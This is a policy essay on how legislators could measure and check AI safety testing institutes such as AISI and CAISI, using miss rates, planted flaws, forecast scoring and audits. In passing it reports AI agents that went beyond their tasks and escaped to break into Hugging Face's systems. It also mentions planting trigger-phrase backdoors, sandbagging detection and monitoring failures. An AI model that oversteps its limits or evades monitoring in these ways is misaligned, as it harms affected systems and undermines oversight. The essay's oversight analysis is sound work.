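Suppose an institute reports 12 serious flaws in a model and the developer fixes all 12. The fix rate is 100%, but if the testers missed a thirteenth, criminals can still use it. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which is sensible but can't protect anyone from a jailbreak that nobody has found.

### Misses and false alarms

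An institute can fail to report a serious danger that was present during testing (a miss) or report one that was not there (a false alarm). Misses leave the public exposed, while false alarms waste developers' time, delay useful products and make people less likely to listen to the next warning.

Here are two invented institutes that each test the same 20 safeguards, five of which have a serious flaw.

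| | Cautious institute | Reluctant institute |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards it calls seriously flawed | 12 | 3 |
| Correct warnings | 5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 7 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 2 |

The reluctant institute could truthfully tell legislators that all of its warnings were correct, and the cautious one could truthfully say that it had missed nothing. Any institute can avoid misses by failing everything it tests, so legislators need to know the number of false alarms as well as the number of misses. They also need to know what the safeguards were for, because seven false alarms may be worth accepting to catch two more ways to get help with a biological weapon.

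In August 2026, OpenAI risked a false alarm by announcing that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI had decided by the release that the model was Critical.

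A judgement can't be scored if it is too vague to be wrong. Gooding also quotes OpenAI's praise of Astra for "respecting task boundaries" and contrasts it with independent tests in which the model went beyond its task. The praise and the test results could both be true of a model that usually stays within bounds. If OpenAI had predicted that Astra would overstep in fewer than 1% of runs, outside testers could have checked that prediction.

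AISI never endorses a model as safe, so its silence about a danger doesn't count as a judgement that the danger is absent. For anyone to count its misses, AISI would have to record before each release which dangers its staff had looked for and what they had concluded about each.

### Flaws that turn up after release

Software companies track the bugs that customers find after the company's own testers have finished. An AI testing institute could similarly measure its escape rate, the share of serious flaws that its testing missed. It would need to write down what it was testing for, wait a fixed time after release, and ask an independent panel which of the flaws discovered in that time the institute should have caught.

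Suppose the institute found 12 serious flaws before release and other people found four more in the next six months. The panel decides that one of the four was outside the scope of the tests. The escape rate is then

3 / (12 + 3) = 20%

If the panel had also counted the fourth flaw, the rate would have been 25%. Because the rate depends so much on the panel's decisions, the institute shouldn't choose who sits on it.

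The panel should consider how long the institute had with the model. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explained that staff often have only a short window before release to learn as much as they can. It would be unfair to blame staff who had the model for one week for missing a flaw that takes three weeks to find. The institute could publish how many days of access it had next to the escape rate.

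The main weakness of an escape rate is that it counts only flaws that someone finds and discloses. Criminals who discover a good jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret. A model with few users may have a low escape rate only because nobody has looked hard for flaws.

An institute can also raise its own escape rate by continuing to look for flaws after release. If legislators had judged CAISI on its escape rate, it would have had a reason not to look for the flaws it apparently found in ChatGPT Agent after release. Listing who found each flaw would let a committee give the institute credit for the escapes it found itself.

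### Planted flaws

Someone outside the testing team can plant flaws on purpose and see how many the testers find, so an institute doesn't have to wait for real flaws to emerge. Software engineers call this error seeding. With an AI model, the developer might train a private copy to answer dangerous questions whenever a certain phrase appears, or switch off one of the rules in a safeguard.

If the testers find seven of ten planted flaws, their estimated detection rate is 70%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If they found 70 of 100, it would run from about 60% to 79%.

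The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real flaws the testers missed. Suppose they found 14 real flaws in the same exercise. If that was 70% of the real flaws, there were 14 / 0.7 = 20, and they missed six. At the ends of the confidence interval for ten planted flaws, they could have missed as few as one or as many as 26, so a committee told only "six" would be far too confident in that figure.

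The developer can also measure false alarms by mixing in clean copies of the model. If testers flag two of ten clean copies, their estimated false-alarm rate is 20%, again with wide uncertainty. The testers must not know how many copies are clean, or they could work out when to stop.

Cyber security already has exercises of this kind. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes staged attacks by CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. Its staff broke into two critical infrastructure organisations and took control of large parts of both networks. Only one organisation's security team noticed the initial intrusion and contained it. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate for the whole country, since the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%, but the result was presumably very useful to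 the organisation that had noticed nothing.

AISI used a similar approach to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and published the results in December 2025. It ran an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may have a hidden problem and another team tries to work out which ones do. A committee could ask for the institute's routine testing to be checked in the same way, with planted flaws hidden among its ordinary work.

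Planted flaws may be much easier to find than real ones, because the people who plant them tend to use tricks they already know. Testers might find nine out of ten familiar jailbreaks and almost none of the new kind that a determined attacker invents. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* similarly criticises many cyber evaluations for relying on documented flaws or known methods of attack. Irregular therefore tests models on real systems with no planted flaws. But nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, so testers can't calculate what share a model has found.

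### Two teams on the same model

An institute can estimate the number of flaws in a model by having two teams search it separately. If half of the flaws the second team finds were also found by the first, then the first team probably found about half of all the flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks.

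Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, with ten flaws on both lists. Team B found ten of A's 20, so B seems to detect about half of what is there. Its 15 flaws would then be half of the total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five that neither found. This method estimates the number of real flaws, and nobody has to plant any. The estimate is still rough. If the teams had seven flaws in common, the estimated total would be 43 instead of 30, and if they had 13, it would be 23.

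The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are likely to fail. Suppose a model has 60 flaws, of which ten are so obvious that any team finds them. Of the other 50, team A finds ten and team B finds five. The teams would probably have about one of these in common by chance, so both would have found 11 of the same flaws. The estimate would be 20 × 15 / 11, or about 27 flaws, which implies that the teams missed three when they actually missed 36.

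Shared tools and training also lower the estimate, because they lead both teams to the same flaws. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. But it can be too high if the teams divide the work, because their findings would then overlap little even if together they had found nearly every flaw. Someone also has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same flaw, as with any count of vulnerabilities.

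The two teams should be as different as possible. In July 2026 AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used AI models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. The staff found and fixed several real problems. AI models may be a good second team because they probably miss different things from the people who built the platform. AISI did not use the exercise to estimate how many problems were left.

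### When institutes test together

The institutes have mostly used joint testing between governments to pool their work, although it looks like an ideal opportunity to compare two teams. One example is AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) gives the results alongside those of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June 2026.

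| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | not given |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

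The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They called the assessment preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selection of tests, and that their overall score came from ExploitBench alone.

These conclusions are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. But the assessment also shows how easily a small test can mislead. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If the institutes had stopped after five, they would have had an even chance of seeing no complete run, and they might have reported that the model could not complete it.

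Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the ExploitBench tests. AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. CAISI updated the joint assessment in August, but AISI's list of blog posts up to late October includes no separate follow-up. A committee could reasonably ask whether the preliminary judgement still holds.

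Agreement between the two institutes is limited evidence that their judgements are right, because they published one set of results from the same tests. If The Last Ones gives a misleading picture of a model, it will mislead both institutes. They would learn more by testing separately with their own tasks and giving their findings to a third party before comparing them.

The international network of institutes could organise this on a larger scale. AISI coordinates the network, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US, according to Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Focuses on AI Measurements and Evaluations*. The network has changed its name and made measurement its main purpose. In a joint exercise in July 2025, institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats to improve their testing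 methods. Agreeing on methods makes results easier to compare, but institutes that all test in the same way will tend to miss the same flaws.

Repeating a test only a few times can also be inconclusive. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. If the two were equally capable and chance alone divided the nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more almost one time in five. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, gave better evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed it three times and no earlier model had completed it.

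### Forecasts with a score

Institutes also make judgements about the future, and staff can score these if they attach a probability and a deadline to each one. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

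Here are three invented forecasts that an institute made in January.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will find a universal jailbreak for the new model within a month | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| An open-weight model will match its cyber score by June | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A model will complete the institute's hardest cyber range by December | 20% | Yes | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

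The errors add up to 0.74, so the Brier score is about 0.25, and the institute did no better than someone who always said 50%. Most of the error comes from the last forecast. If no model had completed the range, the score would have been about 0.05, which is excellent. An institute would need dozens of forecasts before its score meant much. It could also improve the score by picking easy questions, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

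AISI's published estimates of progress show why a record of this kind would be useful. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate makes tasks 2.8 times longer and the second makes them 5.9 times longer. These were estimates of past trends, not forecasts, but anyone who had used either to plan ahead would have expected too little progress. Two errors in the same direction could be chance, but a longer run of them would suggest that AISI tends to underestimate progress. AISI deserves credit for publishing the revisions that make these errors visible.

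Official warnings are often too vague to score. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Horne gave no probability, and people could argue about what counted as unprecedented. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* is easier to score because it warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Someone could check in November 2028 whether any had happened, provided that the NCSC had defined what it would count.

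A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If an institute gives an 80% chance that criminals will exploit a flaw and the developer then repairs it, the forecast counts as a squared error of 0.64, even though the institute did its job. The institute could avoid this by forecasting test results instead of crimes, or by making forecasts that apply only if the developer changes nothing.

The Brier score is least useful for the worst dangers. Suppose one institute puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, and another puts it at one in 10,000. If nothing happens, both score an error of almost zero. One estimate is a hundred times the other, so ministers would want to know which institute was right, but it could take decades of scoring to find out.

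### The range that fell early

AISI informally, and wrongly, forecast that its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, would remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI had written down a 10% chance that any model would solve it by the end of 2026, the squared error of that forecast would have been 0.81.

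Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. An earlier range, The Last Ones, has a route that its designers planted for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it.

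GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in Shanklin's headline were presumably GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

Because the range had no planted route, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone could not show whether the model was too weak or there was no way in. Once other models had got in, the failures became evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was too weak. Until a person or model solves such a range, an institute can't use it to conclude that a model is harmless. AISI could make its next range more informative by hiring human experts to attack it first, with as much time as the models get.

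The experts who designed and checked the network also missed a mistake in a router's set-up. It let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI had intended, so the result may overstate what the models can do. AISI disclosed the mistake and several other limits: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was disabled, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones.

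These limits help explain an apparent disagreement with another evaluator. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network every time. The two findings could both be right, because the targets were different and Zero Energy lacked some of the defences a fully hardened system would have. But AISI's result weakens any reassurance people might have drawn from Irregular's, and it makes OpenAI's Critical rating look more reasonable.

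AISI had also tested Astra in September, so a strict panel might ask whether the December result was an escape. The answer depends on whether AISI had a range as hard as Zero Energy ready in September and on what it told the government about the model then, but neither is public.

### Counting the harm itself

None of the methods so far measures harm itself, but legislators would learn little about an institute from a yearly count of people hurt.

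Disasters are too rare to show whether an institute's judgements are right. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 20 each year without an institute and one in 40 with a very good one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would then be 77% without the institute and 88% with it. After five such years, legislators who had funded the institute would have hardly any more reason than before to think it had worked, even if it had halved the risk.

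Smaller harms are common enough to count, but the figures arrive late and depend on someone noticing the harm. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyber-attacks had been observed. Experts had still not seen one in early November. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A committee that asked at the start of November would have been told that experts had seen no such rise, although it had already begun.

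Even the company running the models can fail to notice what they are doing. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, OpenAI missed several chances to spot what its agents were doing, the earliest in late May, before they broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Better monitoring would have made the figures look worse.

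An institute also has little control over what happens after it reports. AISI and CAISI published their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, and Moonshot released the weights anyway. A yearly count of harm would include any harm people have since done with the weights, although neither institute could have prevented the release.

A good reply to this is that preventing harm is the only reason to have an institute. An institute could find nine out of ten planted flaws and forecast accurately while working on the wrong problem. Figures on harm can reveal this when its scores do not. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. If most of the damage comes from such attacks, a committee should ask how much of its time AISI spends on the newest closed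 models. AISI could answer that open models have been matching closed ones on cyber tasks within months, so early tests of closed models give some warning of what is coming. But it should have to give that answer, and a committee that saw only its detection rate would have no reason to ask for it.

Governments should track harm over several years and note any change in reporting beside the figures. Legislators can learn more from a single serious incident than from the annual total. After each one, an independent investigator could find out whether the institute had tested the model and looked for that danger, and what it had predicted. If the institute had warned the developer and been ignored, the investigator would clear the institute, whereas an annual total would count the incident against it.

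## How legislators can check an institute whose results are partly secret

A committee needs to know which models AISI tested and what AISI found in order to judge whether it spends its time on the right ones. Ministers have declined to confirm some of the names, and AISI warned in its first year that it could not publish every result. There are sound reasons for some of this secrecy, but it also lets an institute choose which parts of its record legislators see.

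### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it helps attackers. Publishing the test questions can spoil the test, because a model trained to refuse exactly those questions would pass however it handled other requests. The institute would then have to write new questions.

Protecting company secrets matters because companies give institutes access to their models voluntarily. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that Britain's ability to get models for evaluation was "very tenuous". A company that found details of an unreleased product in a parliamentary report could stop cooperating, and MPs would then know even less. METR also depends on voluntary access, and it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know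 which developer made it, and that they discuss it by codename.

An institute that holds all the evidence can publish its successes and keep quiet about its mistakes. It can cite "security reasons" to withhold a flaw that would help an attacker, but also to withhold a test that its staff set up badly. Outsiders can't correct errors they never hear about. Readers knew to be careful with the Zero Energy result only because AISI disclosed the mistake in the router's set-up.

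An institute can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its figures and keeping its methods secret. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that three serious flaws remain unfixed, since AISI has already announced that it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The names of tested models are commercially sensitive before launch but rarely afterwards, because developers often describe AISI's tests in their own system cards. Narayan referred MPs to those documents in July, six months after declining to give them a running commentary on which models AISI was testing.

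An institute can publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Burnham released the warning from de Zoete and Burnikell the day after they wrote it. But unfixed flaws and private test questions have to stay secret for a while, so someone has to examine them on the public's behalf.

### What MPs found out in 2026

On 8 July Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested to Narayan that AISI was not testing any of the most powerful models because it had no legal power to obtain them. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). This was a claim about coverage, so it was more useful than a total number of evaluations and specific enough to check. It stopped being true in September, when Anthropic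 released Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested.

After a first question that the minister could easily correct, Maynard asked a better one, based on published test results. AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and a compressed testing window had left it with only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, although Maynard was by then complaining that the tests were incomplete. But Narayan also offered the committee more detail on what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations".

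The committee also asked in July to meet AISI. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had replied that week, but offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI may have had an excuse, since it was moving to a new department and dealing with the incident in its cyber tests, but the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry.

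On the day Byrne wrote, Narayan told the Commons about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including AISI's own. As Anthropic noted, AISI had published its report on 4 August, so the incident was public on its website nearly five weeks before the minister's statement. Parliament does not normally sit in August, which explains some of the gap. Later in September, Narayan answered a separate letter from Byrne, about regulation, by enclosing a copy of an article Narayan had written for the Times.

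In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited AISI to a public hearing. De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October alongside Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and a senior official from the business department. The committee's programme for the hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), listed them on the last of three panels, after AI researchers and then representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

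MPs put the evidence of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to the companies straight away, and asked them how they worked with AISI. MPs could use the same method to check AISI's results. If a company had just told them which safeguards it changed after AISI's tests, AISI could not easily give a vaguer or more flattering account an hour later.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. According to the committee, the UK lacks, among other things, legal powers over access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and any power to stop a release. Legislation on these points would give the government much more control over companies, but none of the ten gaps concerns how Parliament should judge AISI's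 own work.

By convention, the government has until mid-January 2027 to reply. Burnham gave some indication of its thinking on 30 November, when he announced four principles for AI, including independent verification. According to Byrne's transcript, independent experts, perhaps embedded in the companies, should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. Burnham applied the principle to developers, but it is just as relevant to a state evaluator that reports on its own performance.

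The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to keep its new AI inquiry open, track commitments and return to unanswered questions. Parliament's formal arrangements do not cover this work.

### Briefings, auditors and case files

A confidential briefing is the quickest way to learn about secret work. The committee could take up Narayan's offer in private, for example, and ask what AISI had not had time to test in Mythos 5. But the institute would decide what to show, and few MPs could tell a thorough test from a weak one. A briefing can also silence critics, because a member who still had doubts could not explain them in public. Sending the questions in advance would help, because the institute would then have to answer them or refuse.

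Committees can get help with technical questions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists that committee's powers to require documents, examine witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. Other select committees have similar powers. An adviser who had run AI evaluations could tell MPs to ask how long each model had to work on a task. But the adviser would not normally see secret files, and when ministers refuse to hand over papers, a committee may need the support of the whole House.

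The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is designed to handle secret evidence. Its nine MPs and peers oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the parent body of the National Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister can keep damaging material out of the ISC's reports, but the Justice and Security Act 2013 requires the committee to state in each report whether anything has been left out. AISI is not an intelligence agency, so it falls within the ISC's remit only if the committee's written agreement with the prime minister covers AISI's work. ISC reports can also be slow to come out. Its report on Russia was published in July 2020, nine months after the committee sent it to the prime minister, and AI developers can replace a model in less time.

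In the United States, Congress often passes laws that require a public report with a classified annex. That format would suit CAISI, which does some of its testing in classified environments. The committees that oversee the Commerce Department would be the obvious recipients, but the intelligence committees have more experience with classified evidence. Congress would have to decide who reads the annex, because otherwise it might go unread.

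Auditors from the National Audit Office, who can see AISI's records, could check that the published totals match the test files and that AISI has not changed its definitions during the year. They could then publish their conclusion but not the files. They would need technical help to judge whether a test was any good.

The most revealing check would be to read some complete case files. A file should contain the plan for a test, a selection of transcripts, the report to the developer, the developer's reply and the result of any retest. Suppose an institute has 40 files and an auditor picks ten at random. If eight of the 40 evaluations were superficial, the auditor has a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If only two were superficial, the chance is much lower:

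1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%

A random sample of files is good at revealing widespread problems but can easily miss rare ones, so the auditor should always read the files on the most capable models and choose only the rest at random. If two experts spent three days on each of ten files, the audit would take 60 working days. That is less than 0.3% of the more than 20,000 days that AISI's technical staff work each year.

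An auditor who samples from the institute's own list of evaluations can't find one that staff left off, and staff would be most tempted to leave off an evaluation that went badly wrong. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a separate record, such as a developer's record of when it gave the institute access, and check that each entry has a matching file.

### Outside experts and withheld evidence

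Recent reviews of Anthropic show what outside experts can do with evidence the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

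Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and their review corrected that impression without publishing the examples. They called the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied on a document that Anthropic had written.

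METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including where it disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

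The redactions stopped readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what it showed. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no redacted information from the four companies involved had been important to its conclusions. Without these statements, the two reports would have looked equally complete. The disclosure also allowed an MP, Byrne, to raise Anthropic's redactions with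 the prime minister at the Liaison Committee on 30 November without having seen any of the hidden evidence.

A reviewer of AISI should have at least the same rights, and AISI should have no veto. AISI could remove details that would help an attacker or expose a company's secrets, but would have to give the reason each time. METR's planned review of the July incident would be a good opportunity to try this.

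Independent reviewers are hard to find because few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. In the September House of Commons letter, Onwurah raised a similar problem about Matt Clifford, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the chair step aside from particular decisions. A review panel for AISI should face the same question. The panel could also include people from fields such as aviation safety, who would know less about AI but have no reason to please an AI company.

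### Dials and tin openers

In the early 1990s the policy researchers Neil Carter, Rudolf Klein and Patricia Day studied performance indicators in British government. They distinguished between "dials" and "tin openers". People can judge performance from a dial alone, because everyone agrees which readings are good, while a tin opener only gives them a reason to investigate.

The number of days AISI takes to answer a committee measures its performance almost directly, since nobody would argue that two months is better than two days. A change in coverage has to be explained before MPs can judge it. If an institute's coverage falls from 92% to 60%, a company may have refused access, staff may have chosen to study fewer models in more depth, or several developers may have released models in the same week. MPs can't tell from the figure which of these happened, but they know to ask the institute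 about them.

If a committee uses an institute's figures only to prompt questions, a well-prepared director can explain away almost any of them. Such a committee will put less pressure on the institute than star ratings, which treated a few numbers as direct measures of performance, put on English hospitals. But hospitals gamed even waiting times, which are fairly easy to measure. Most figures about AI testing depend much more on staff's own judgement about what counts as serious, fixed or in scope, so treating them as direct measures of performance would probably produce more gaming for less improvement.

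Legislators could reasonably use some measures to judge an institute's performance directly, if they cover a few things it controls, such as replying to committees and publishing its figures on time. They should use the other measures to prompt questions, and ask the same questions again the following year to see if the explanations have held up.

### A one-page annual return

AISI could give Parliament one page of figures each year, with the same six measures in the same order. The table below is a possible draft. Before each year began, the institute would fix the definitions and the list of models that count.

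| Measure | What it shows | How staff could game it | Who checks it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: models, versions, risk areas and staff days | How much testing took place | Split one evaluation into several; run quick tests on harmless models | National Audit Office, from the test files | Yes |
| Coverage: share of listed models tested before release, with days of access | Which important models the institute missed | Drop a model from the list after its developer refuses access | National Audit Office, using developers' access records | Yes, but no names before release |
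| Findings fixed: serious flaws found, confirmed fixed and still open | Whether the testing changed anything | Downgrade unfixed flaws; suggest easy repairs | Outside experts, who regrade a sample | Totals now, details after the fix |
| Misses: planted flaws not found, and flaws that others found after release | How far to trust a clean result | Plant easy flaws; narrow the scope afterwards | An independent panel, which also plants the flaws | Rates yes, techniques no |
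| Forecasts: probability, deadline and result | Whether the institute understands where the risks are heading | Choose easy questions; use vague wording | The same panel, which sets some of the questions | Yes, some only after the deadline |
| Own incidents: number, severity and days taken to report them | Whether the testing itself endangers people | Define "incident" narrowly; monitor less | An outside investigator with access to security logs | Yes, once staff have contained them |

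Each measure makes it harder to game another. Staff who ran quick tests to raise the number of evaluations would probably miss more planted flaws, and staff who dropped difficult models from the list to raise coverage would have to explain the change. An institute could still game several measures at once, but only by misleading several different checkers.

The page also needs one line on what the institute could not test that year and why. If AISI had supplied this in the summer of 2026, Maynard would not have had to point out the gaps in its testing of GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.

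Some of the institute's answers would have to be confidential. It could send the full answers to the auditors, the outside experts and a small group of MPs and peers with access to secret material. Everyone else would get a public version, with a statement from the auditors on whether anything left out would change a reader's conclusions. The select committee would then question the director in public, without needing to have seen the secret version.

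Here are two years of returns from an invented institute.

| Measure | Last year | This year | Question for the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 14 | 22 | How many of the extra eight were new versions of old models? |
| Listed models tested before release | 12 of 13 | 9 of 15 | Who decided that you would not test the other six? |
| Serious flaws confirmed fixed | 18 of 24 | 20 of 22 | Has your standard for "serious" changed? |
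| Planted flaws found | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Were this year's flaws as hard to find? |
| Forecast error (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.24 | Did you mostly expect too little progress, or too much? |
| Own incidents | 0 | 3 | Were you monitoring your tests last year? |

Three of these figures moved in the right direction and three in the wrong one, but direction alone doesn't show whether the institute improved. The rise in incidents might be the most encouraging change, because staff may have discovered the three incidents only after they started to monitor their tests. The rise from seven planted flaws found to nine might be luck. The fall in coverage is probably the most serious change.

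The return would not cost much, since an institute needs most of these figures to manage its own work. The planted flaws and outside experts would take significant money and staff time, so a small institute like CAISI might have to start by reporting only activity, coverage and incidents. AISI would probably have to leave several lines blank in its first return too, and MPs could then ask when it expected to fill them in.
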